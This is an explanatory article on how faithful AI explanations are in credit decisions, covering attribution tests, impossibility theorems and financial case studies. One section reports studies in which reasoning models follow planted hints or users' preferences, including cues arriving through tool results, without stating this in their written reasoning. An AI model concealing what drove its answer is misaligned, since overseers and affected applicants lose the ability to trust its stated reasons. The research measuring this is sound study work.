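Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on long reviews. The Qwen result is the most convincing of the three because the two versions agree even though they damage the text in different ways. Replacement is also flawed because the borrowed text can contain hints that push the answer one way. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model to cope with damaged inputs before testing it, but the test then applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the one that made the decision.

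### What the comparison with random words found

ICE tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and four English tasks. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and score type had a win rate below 50%. Sixteen of the 18 were between 40% and 50%, so those explanations were about as good as random words, which is still too poor to rely on. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too strong for these 16. The clearest failures came from gradient scores on four short film phrases, where the top-scored word was "a" or "uses" and the explanation lost to every random set.

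The win rates also depend on details that a lender might never report. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, rewording the prompt lowered the win rate of attention scores from 72.7% to 43.4%. On German texts, the rate was 47.2% when the test kept a tenth of the words and 66.6% when it kept half. A faithfulness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the share of words kept and how the test removed the rest.

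One of the datasets includes the words that people marked as justifying each answer. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much these words overlapped with the model's top-scored words, and found almost no correlation between overlap and win rate. The correlations for three models and two attribution methods were all between −0.02 and 0.04. The test covered only one dataset and small, older models, and noise in the individual win rates would also pull the correlations towards zero, so it doesn't prove that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated in general. But the result gives a bank no reason to think an explanation is faithful just because its loan officers would have picked the same words.

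### A test that rewarded keeping more words

Soft-perturbation tests, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, try to damage the text less abruptly. They blank out tokens at random by setting their embeddings to zero, and a token's attribution score is its chance of staying. The sufficiency version is

score = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀,

where Δ is the change in the model's output probabilities after this partial blanking, and Δ₀ is the change when every token is blank.

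*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that keeping words in proportion to their scores rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. Suppose method A scores four words 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and method B scores them 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04. Both methods rank the words the same way, but A keeps 1.6 words on average and B keeps 0.88. The model gets more of the original text under A, so its output changes less and A will usually get a better faithfulness score.

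The effect was large enough to make random scores look good. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Original sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |

The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a set target π:

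(1/*m*) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π, for a text of *m* words.

With a target of 0.4, A needs no change and B needs α = 0.5, which makes its scores identical to A's. The two methods then tie, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

After the correction, random scores came last on average in the sufficiency test for both models, Llama and Mistral. But in the removal test, which takes out high-scoring words, random scores still beat three of the eight methods for one model and two for the other. Most methods did better than random only at targets above about 0.5, when more than half of the words counted as important. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Grad-ELLM had the best average in the removal test for both models, but its designers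 also designed the test, so someone else should repeat the comparison. The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but a text with blank embeddings is still unlike a normal one.

### Random weights and planted reasons

A randomised-model check replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. The new model has learned nothing about loans, so if the late payments still score highest by a similar margin, the scores must come largely from the text or the attribution method, not from what the trained model learned. The check can expose a bad method, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is good, because scores can change with the weights and still be wrong. A partial resemblance between the two explanations is also hard to interpret. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline,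 so some of the input's pattern remains whatever the weights are.

Planting a known rule in the training data gives evaluators a better idea of what a correct explanation should be. For example, a lender could fine-tune a test model on files in which an invented branch code decides every refusal, then check whether the attribution method ranks that code first. Sovrano's test of rule extraction used the same approach.

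However, the model may not learn to use the invented code that was planted as the reason for its decisions, or it may reach the same answer from other information. A method that ranks the code low would then be right but would be scored as wrong. An invented code is also much easier to find than a tendency the model learned from thousands of ordinary files, so a method that finds planted codes may not find such tendencies.

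### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Attention and gradient scores can point to completely different words. On the film phrase, attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive", while the gradients picked out "a" and "movie". It is easy to guess which explanation is better there, but not for a refusal based on late payments, income and house moves, because any of the three could plausibly matter most.

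Faithfulness tests can disagree about which explanation method is better. When Basu and Chakraborty tested Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, attention scored slightly higher than gradients if they deleted the other words (86.4% against 83.7%), but much lower if they replaced them (42.6% against 83.4%). Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) had already found in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that such tests can contradict one another.

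Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign different importance to the same input without either being wrong. But the applicant receives only one letter, and a lender that tries several methods can choose the most convenient result. A model's owner can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations look harmless, so an auditor needs to query the model as well as read the explanations. If two methods differ on how much the applicant's house moves mattered, changing the moves in the file and rerunning the model will usually be more informative than adding a third method.

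### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Self-explanations need different tests because they are ordinary text, with no scores to rank. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

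*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models, nearly all with public weights, using 498 exam questions and six types of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, and the models acknowledged following a user's suggestion in 53.9% of cases. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

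A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Final answers are also normally much shorter, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a reader who sees only the final answer will usually find no mention of the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

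*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees. Each prompt contained a cue about the user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. The cue either stated the preference directly or left the model to infer it from raw material.

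A passing mention of the cue wasn't enough in this test. The reasoning had to state that the model was tailoring its answer to the preference. The share of all answers that follow the preference without saying so is

unstated share = share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state it).

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state it, the unstated share is 20%.

All 15 models acknowledged the tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. Moving the cue from the user's message to a tool result lowered the rate by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap for seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mainly because it acknowledged tailoring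 to cues in the user's message less often.

This matters for systems like the one at DBS, in which agents collect documents and draft a credit memo. If an email in the file shows that a manager wants the loan approved, the draft could favor approval without the reasoning mentioning the manager's preference. However, each question in the experiment had only two sides, so some answers will have matched the preference by coincidence, leaving no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue. They also used one language model to judge the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher rates for every model, though it confirmed the main pattern. Neither this study nor Young's covers the newest closed models, and the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a poor guide to them.

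### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Reasoning can mention all the right facts and still have no effect on the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model reached opposite answers to the same question. The step-by-step reasoning stayed highly similar and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. The similarity suggests that much of the text would have appeared whichever answer the model gave. It doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful, because one different step in a long text can justify a different answer.

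*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a stricter test for models that write down intermediate results before deciding. Suppose the lender's model fills in a short form, "late payments: 2, income: low", and a fixed rule turns the form into a decision. Even if the model's decision matches the rule, the model may have ignored the form and decided directly from the application. So the tester changes the form to "late payments: 0, income: high" and lets the model continue. The model passes only if its decision matches the rule both before and after the change.

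Researchers have developed many other tests for written explanations, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked whether seven of them work. They made pairs of models that give the same answer for different known reasons. For example, they altered one model's knowledge so that Berlin is the capital of France, and another's so that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful only to the first. They then measured each test's diagnosticity, a concept from Chan, Kong and Liang:

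D = probability that the test gives the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one.

Guessing would give 0.50. The table shows the lowest and highest results over four tasks and two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | What the tester does | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Inserts a word that changes the answer, and looks for it in the explanation | 0.00 |
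| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.01–0.08 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.29–0.75 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.27–0.82 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts errors into the reasoning | 0.41–0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning, which shouldn't change the answer | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, on reasoning written before the answer | Compares the input's attribution scores for the answer with those for the explanation | 0.32–0.94 |

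None of the seven tests was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, with a significant advantage in five of eight comparisons. The scores near zero understate how well those tests work, because the tests give only a pass or a fail. Both explanations often get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the filler-token test by the change in the answer's probability, its diagnosticity for Qwen on simple facts rose from 0.01 to 0.82.

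The highest figure, 0.94, is also doubtful. It comes from a task on analogies between cities and countries, where the changes to the models' knowledge mostly seem to have failed. The models are small and date from 2024, but Zaman and Srivastava repeated four tests on versions of Qwen 2.5 with up to 72 billion weights and found no clear improvement. A supplier that reports a high score on one of these tests should therefore show that the test can distinguish true reasons from false ones.

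### Guiding written explanations with attribution scores

Some researchers try to make self-explanations more faithful by tying them to attribution scores. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extracts the input words that mattered most to a prediction and feeds them through an additional network that guides the written explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, from the ACL 2026 conference, changes the model's training instead. It builds a large collection of decisions, written explanations and attribution scores, and measures whether the parts of the input that drove the decision also drove the explanation. It then uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. The attribution scores determine which explanation is better. After training, the scores for the decision and the explanation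 were more alike, with no loss of accuracy, and the gains carried over to other subject areas. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data produced much smaller gains.

This would be useful to a lender that wants its letters to match its attribution scores. But the letters can only be as faithful as those scores, and in ICE nearly a third of the combinations did no better than random words under deletion, so training could produce fluent explanations that match a wrong ranking.

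*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation by contradicting it and checking whether the prediction shifts, rather than by using attribution scores. It then revises the explanation repeatedly to increase that shift. For our applicant, the tester might add "the late payments do not matter" and see whether the model still refuses. FaithLM's explanations scored higher than ordinary self-explanations and agreed better with human rationales. But the method optimises the same score that it reports, and agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Deleting the late payments from the file would be a stronger test, because the added sentence could change the model's answer even if the late payments played no part in the original refusal.

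## What can an explanation prove about a decision?

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still reveal almost nothing about how the model would treat another file, even one very similar to the applicant's. Several theorems establish when this happens, and they hold even when the lender is honest and the software computes every explanation exactly.

### Two models with the same explanation

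Suppose a lender's model uses a single number *x*, such as the applicant's debts divided by her annual income, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk score is above 1.3. Here are two possible models:

f(*x*) = *x*

g(*x*) = *x* + 0.5 sin²(10π*x*)

Suppose two lenders score applicants on their debt, *x*, and refuse those whose scores are too high. The first lender's model gives a score equal to *x*. The second adds a smooth ripple that rises to 0.5 and falls back to zero in every interval of 0.1. At *x* = 1, both models give a score of 1 and a slope of 1. An applicant with that debt would get the loan from either lender, with the same gradient explanation that slightly more debt would raise her score slightly. At *x* = 1.05, the first model gives 1.05 and the second gives 1.55, so the first lender would still approve her and the second would refuse. The explanation is true of both models,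 so she can't use it to find out which model a lender uses.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a general version of this. They start from the set of all functions that the model could be, given what the applicant already knows about it. Once she sees her own result, she can keep only the functions that produce that result. Call these *F*₁. Once she sees the explanation, she can keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. Call these *F*₂. The explanation is informative if *F*₂ is less complex than *F*₁:

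Rₙ(*F*₂) < Rₙ(*F*₁), where Rₙ(*F*) = E [ max over h in *F* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ h(*x*ᵢ) ].

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. We draw *n* random applicants, toss a coin to give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the set that fits the labels best. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with only one function has a complexity of 0. If ruling out some functions doesn't lower the complexity, the remaining functions can treat other applicants in as many ways as before.

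This definition excludes some faithful explanations, such as "The model refused because its output was 'refuse'", because they rule out nothing.

For gradients, the proof starts with any function that gives our applicant's result and fits the random labels. None of the random applicants will have exactly her features, so a small region around her features contains none of them. Inside that region, we can replace the function with a piece that has the required slope and joins smoothly to the rest. The new function gives the required explanation and fits the labels as well as before.

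SHAP uses the model's outputs for files far from the applicant's, so changing the model only near her file isn't enough to produce the required scores. But her scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for files that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep enough decision tree can fit each random applicant in a tiny region that contains none of those files, and still produce the required scores. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to both fit the random applicants and produce those scores.

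| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | The model is a tree of any depth |
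| Counterfactual found by a local search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth |
| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest | | The model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The perfect anchor and the nearest counterfactual do better because they describe a whole region. If no file closer than the counterfactual gets a different decision, the applicant knows how the model treats everyone within that distance. In practice, software estimates an anchor's precision from samples, and Günther and colleagues note that counterfactual tools return a nearby file that may not be the nearest.

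Their definition undervalues ordinary counterfactuals, because under it a fact about a single file counts for nothing. If the lender has checked that our applicant would have got the loan with an income of 3,500 euros, that is useful to her even if it doesn't show what the decision would be at 3,400. The proofs also assume numerical features that vary continuously. Our loan table has only eight possible files, so each output we learn reveals an eighth of the table. Long texts are probably closer to the continuous case because they have so many variants, but applying the theorems to language models is an extrapolation.

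### The same scores for opposite models

Shapley values have a similar problem even in our small loan table. Here it is again, with a second invented model that differs in two rows:

| Facts from the applicant's own file | First model's probability of refusal | Second model's probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Late payments | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.30 | **0.70** |
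| House moves | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Late payments and income | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Late payments and house moves | 0.50 | **0.90** |
| Income and house moves | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Late payments score 0.367 in both models, income 0.217 and house moves 0.017. Changing the applicant's income to 3,500 euros would get her approved in the first model but raise her probability of refusal to 0.90 in the second. Compared with the first model, income adds 0.40 more in the second when it comes first in the order and 0.40 less when it comes last, so its average is the same in both.

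Once we know the applicant's own result, her three scores give three equations for the seven other numbers in the table. With 20 facts, there would be 20 equations for 1,048,575 numbers.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove an impossibility result for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, which is Shapley's efficiency condition. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME.

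The theorem concerns questions about small changes to the applicant's file. An applicant may want to know whether a somewhat higher income would help or hurt her, and a validator may want to know whether the model responds to a certain feature at all. Suppose someone answers such a yes-or-no question by applying any rule to the scores. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of answering "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is its chance of answering "no" when that is correct, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

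specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

The proof needs two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the small range of changes in question, and the model must be flexible enough to bend outside that range, as neural networks of moderate size are. With one feature, for example, completeness requires the score to equal f(*x*) minus the average output on the baseline. We can make the function rise or fall near *x*, then raise or lower it near the baseline to give the score any value. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score, and any rule based on the score gives the same answer for both.

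This is a worst case, and the explanations might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the networks' outputs changed as the attribution scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The experiment didn't include language models.

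The scores still correctly divide the gap between the applicant and the baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow in general. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on which quantity the software divides among the features.

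Querying the model directly avoids the problem. To find out whether a feature matters, a validator can try *n* random values of it. If the model's slope never exceeds L, the chance of detecting a change of at least ε within a range δ is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

with no false alarms. For a change of 1% in the output, a range of 5% and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries. Checking one specific change still takes only one query if the output isn't random.

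### Showing that a refusal was wrong

An applicant who disputes a refusal needs to show more than what the model did. She has to show that the decision should have been different. Freiesleben and colleagues define contestability by the lender's own standards. Suppose the lender wants to approve people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose probability of repayment is above a threshold τ. A refusal is *normatively* contestable if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is *epistemically* contestable if the lender misjudged what her features imply:

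p̂(*x̃*) ≤ τ although p(*x*) > τ.

Here p(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with her features, p̂ is the model's estimate, and *x̃* is her file as the lender recorded it. The error can therefore come from the model or from the file.

Now suppose everyone agrees that a higher income makes repayment more likely, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient for repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's estimate must then be wrong for somebody with a similar file, provided that the intuition about income is right and LIME fits well enough. The fit is good enough if LIME's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of its income term. To see why, suppose the model were right about everyone nearby. Its estimates would then never fall as income rises, and the closest that such a function can get to a falling line is a flat one. LIME's error would be at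 least the variance of the falling line, which contradicts the good fit. (The proof also assumes that LIME varies the features independently.)

But the decision about the applicant can still be correct. In their counterexample, a feature *x* runs from 0 to 1, the true probability of repayment is *x*, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* above it. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME fits the model perfectly and gives a slope of −2, which is the wrong direction because repayment becomes more likely as *x* rises. The model's estimate of 0.8 is also wrong, because the true probability is 0.6. Yet both probabilities are above the threshold, so approval is the right decision for this applicant and for everyone whose *x* is within 0.1 of theirs.

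Counterfactuals and anchors can also show that the lender decides some similar case wrongly, but this may not help the applicant either. The same model refuses someone at 0.20, with an estimate of 0.40, and approves someone at 0.26, with an estimate of 0.52. The refused applicant can point out that a very similar person got a loan, but the lender's mistake was approving that person.

Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in a decision tree trained on 800 of 1,000 German credit records and tested on the rest. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. These decisions look absurd together, and at least one is presumably wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. The tree was also a poor model. It was 68% accurate, and approving everyone would have been more accurate because 70% of the people in the data had good credit.

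### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

The simplest evidence is an error in the file. Suppose our applicant can prove that the late payments belong to someone with the same name. If the lender corrects the file and runs the first model again, her probability of refusal falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and she gets the loan. This argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected file, which the lender can't deny without questioning its own model. To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the facts the lender used and be able to test the model on different ones.

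She could also show that equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 30 of them would approve her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision is correct given her features, so at least 30% are wrong. This is a good reason to review the decision, but this lower bound can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. If all 100 models make the same mistake, the bound is zero.

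Finally, the applicant can offer evidence that was not in the model's input, such as a new job contract. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender should take it into account. Their reason is that more information never makes an ideal predictor less accurate on average, because the predictor can ignore it.

The proof holds for a threshold of 50% but not for every other threshold. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 30%, and 100 applicants each have a risk of 20%. It approves them all and makes 20 mistakes. New evidence then shows that half of them have a risk of 40% and the other half have no risk. The lender now refuses the first 50, of whom 30 would have repaid, so it makes 30 mistakes. It may still prefer this outcome, because its low threshold implies that it considers a default worse than a lost customer. There is therefore still a case for considering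 new evidence, but it depends on the cost of mistakes rather than their number. In practice the lender also has no model that can assess arbitrary new facts, so the applicant has to persuade a person.

### Real models are not arbitrary functions

The design and training of a lender's model limit which functions it can be, and the theorems allow for such limits. If the slope of the risk score can't change faster than β per unit, the score at a distance *h* from the applicant lies within β*h*²/2 of the straight line given by her explanation. In the two-function example, the line gives a score of 1.05 at *x* = 1.05. Any β below 200 keeps the actual score under 1.3, so the explanation guarantees approval. Any such limit excludes g, whose slope changes at rates of up to 987.

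The limit has to apply to the function's fine detail. Keeping the function close to a straight line isn't enough, because the rippled function is never more than 0.5 from one, and Günther and colleagues prove that gradients stay uninformative even when the ripples are much smaller. Limiting only the slope doesn't help either. If the slope never exceeds 4, the score at 1.05 is at most 1.2, but the applicant can work that out from her own score and that limit, without an explanation.

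Some accurate image classifiers have slopes that change slowly, so complex models can be simple in this way. This is harder to expect from a language model, because a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a medical note and the output should change just as abruptly. Bilodeau and colleagues found unreliable attribution scores in networks trained in the ordinary way, so ordinary training isn't enough to make the scores reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

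The objection therefore works only for a lender that can state and support a limit on its model. The theorems also classify explanations only as informative or not, without measuring how informative they are, so explanations may be useful even if the model isn't close to linear.

### Reporting how stable an explanation is

A lender can instead keep a complex model and report how much its explanations vary between similar files. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius *r* and a number δ such that, for any two files within *r* of the applicant's, their explanations differ by at most δ times the distance between the files. They prove that locally stable gradients are informative for any differentiable model with a limited slope. The slope of g jumps from 1 at *x* = 1 to 16.7 at *x* = 1.025, so a lender using g would have to report a very large δ.

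The lender still has to establish δ. If it computes the slope of g at 0.95, 1 and 1.05, it gets exactly 1 each time, and g looks as stable as f. Random test points would soon reveal this ripple but could miss a narrower one, so a finite number of tests supports a claim of stability without proving it. For free text, someone also has to decide which files count as similar.

An explanation can be stable across similar files and still change when the lender retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two such features have equal effects and play the same role, for every model in which one ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does. In a simulation with two features of equal effect, the ranking of their SHAP scores flipped close to half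 the time. A lender's letters could therefore start citing house moves instead of income after a routine update, with no change in the model's accuracy.

### Using many explanations

A supervisor who collects thousands of explanations learns more than an applicant who receives one if the model is simple enough for each explanation to be informative. Günther and colleagues argue that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them will be too. They leave measuring how much a set of explanations reveals to future work. In the two-function example, both models have the same scores and slopes at 1.1, 1.2 and every further tenth, but a single query at 1.05 distinguishes them.

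Large samples are more useful for questions about averages. Suppose a supervisor takes 1,000 random refusals, removes the house moves from each file and runs the model again, and 120 of the refusals become approvals. The supervisor can then be fairly confident that house moves make the difference in about 10% to 14% of refusals, however irregularly the model behaves from one file to the next. That result comes from queries rather than attribution scores, and it doesn't establish whether the lender was wrong to refuse any particular applicant among the 120.

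## What have tests on financial decisions found?

The impossibility results describe worst cases, so a lender can't use them to estimate how often explanations go wrong in practice. Tests on financial data usually compare two explanations of the same prediction, such as a language model's stated reasons and its Shapley values. If the two disagree, researchers need further evidence to determine which one is wrong.

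### Do models know what moves their own predictions?

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on three prediction tasks: which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which borrowers would repay a loan, and which Hong Kong finance professionals would let their licences expire. The models had no training for these tasks. Each prompt listed the facts of one case and asked for a probability.

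The researchers then computed SHAP scores for 250 cases per task. Each loan file had 21 features. With four random feature orders and five reference applicants, scoring one applicant took about 4 · (21 + 1) · 5 = 440 model calls. Scoring all 250 took about 110,000 calls per model for the loan task alone.

In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether a feature's effect was positive, negative or neutral. To get the corresponding label from SHAP, they correlated the feature's values with its SHAP scores across the cases. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. They did this only for numerical features.

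| Model | Stated direction matches SHAP | Same, when asked for a rationale | Prediction quality (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.526 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.614 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.551 |

The figures are averages over the three tasks. Guessing among three directions would match 33% of the time. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random positive case, such as a repaid loan, than to a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

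Asking for a rationale raised every model's average agreement with SHAP, but it lowered agreement in four of the 12 combinations of model and task. The three tasks have only 47 numerical features in total, so small differences mean little. Llama matched SHAP on 21 of the 47 features with or without a rationale, and its average rose only because it was taken across tasks with different numbers of features.

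AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models answered from associations with words such as "profit" and "cash" in the feature names, and suggest replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this. The wording of the question may also have caused some of the mismatches. In the bankruptcy task, a "positive" effect meant that bankruptcy became more likely, but a model may have answered "positive" for profits because profits are good for a company. Both mismatches that the researchers illustrate come from this task.

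SHAP is also an imperfect measure. The researchers acknowledge that using other reference cases or more orders could change the scores. Noise from using only four orders also pulls the correlations towards zero, which makes features look neutral. The same happens when a feature raises the risk at both very low and very high values. These problems make it hard to say how often the models' stated reasons were wrong. But a lender could hardly put those reasons in a letter when the best available check contradicts about half of them.

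The researchers also compared the language models' SHAP scores with those of LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees and trained on the data. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. Two models can rely on different facts and SHAP can be right about both, so the low agreement doesn't count against the explanations. It is a better reason to doubt the language models' predictions, which were also weak. Their AUC for loans was between 0.59 and 0.67, and two of the four did worse than guessing on licences.

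*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divergence for three models on loans from LendingClub, a US lending platform. The models in both studies date from 2024 and have at most 9 billion weights, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's largest models.

### When a language model explains another model's score

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* used somewhat newer language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to explain the predictions of two conventional credit models, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) and XGBoost. Both credit models predicted defaults on LendingClub loans from 24 features.

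As translators, the language models received a ranking of the features and had to return it unchanged. They made one error in 3,000 attempts, when Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months". The experiment tested only whether the models could copy a list. A letter to an applicant also has to get the direction of each effect right and avoid unsupported claims about causes.

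As independent explainers, the models were given the applicant's details and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four features that mattered most. The table gives the average share of the four they got right. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would score 0.167 on average.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
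|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Without examples, half of these results are worse than random. A likely reason is that the language models named the factors that usually matter in lending, while these credit models relied on others. Two solved examples improved the results, but GPT-4-turbo still named all four features correctly for only 13 of 500 applicants with the logistic regression and three of 500 with XGBoost.

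The models did no better when they had to rank all 24 features. Among the features in both top-20 lists, Kendall's τ ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 for XGBoost and from 0.13 to 0.40 for the logistic regression. These figures cover only GPT-4-turbo and Claude, because Gemini never returned a complete list.

The scoring was strict about near-duplicate features. The 24 features include a loan's grade and sub-grade, and the low and high ends of a credit score range, which are typically four points apart. A language model that names the grade when the reference ranking has the sub-grade gets no credit, although an applicant would hardly notice the difference. The reference ranking for the logistic regression also depends on how the analyst scaled the features, because it measures each contribution from a feature value of zero. Still, the language models had no access to the credit models' calculations,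 so there is no reason to expect them to reconstruct the rankings.

### Scoring a company's description of its risks

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, applied Shapley values to text. They gave GPT-5.2 the risk section of a company's annual report and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They treated each heading and the text under it as one feature. Six headings have only 64 combinations, so they could calculate exact Shapley values. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

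Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it collapsed, got the maximum score of 10. Credit risks contributed 4.04, market and liquidity risks 2.75, and the other four headings a combined 3.21. Chen and Guo consider this consistent with the collapse. But they also say that rising interest rates and a rush of withdrawals were central to the bank's failure, and these belong under market and liquidity risks, which made only the second-largest contribution. GPT-5.2 was released long after the collapse, so it may have scored the bank partly from memory. Wells Fargo's report for 2024 also got a 10, so the score doesn't distinguish the bank that failed from the one that survived.

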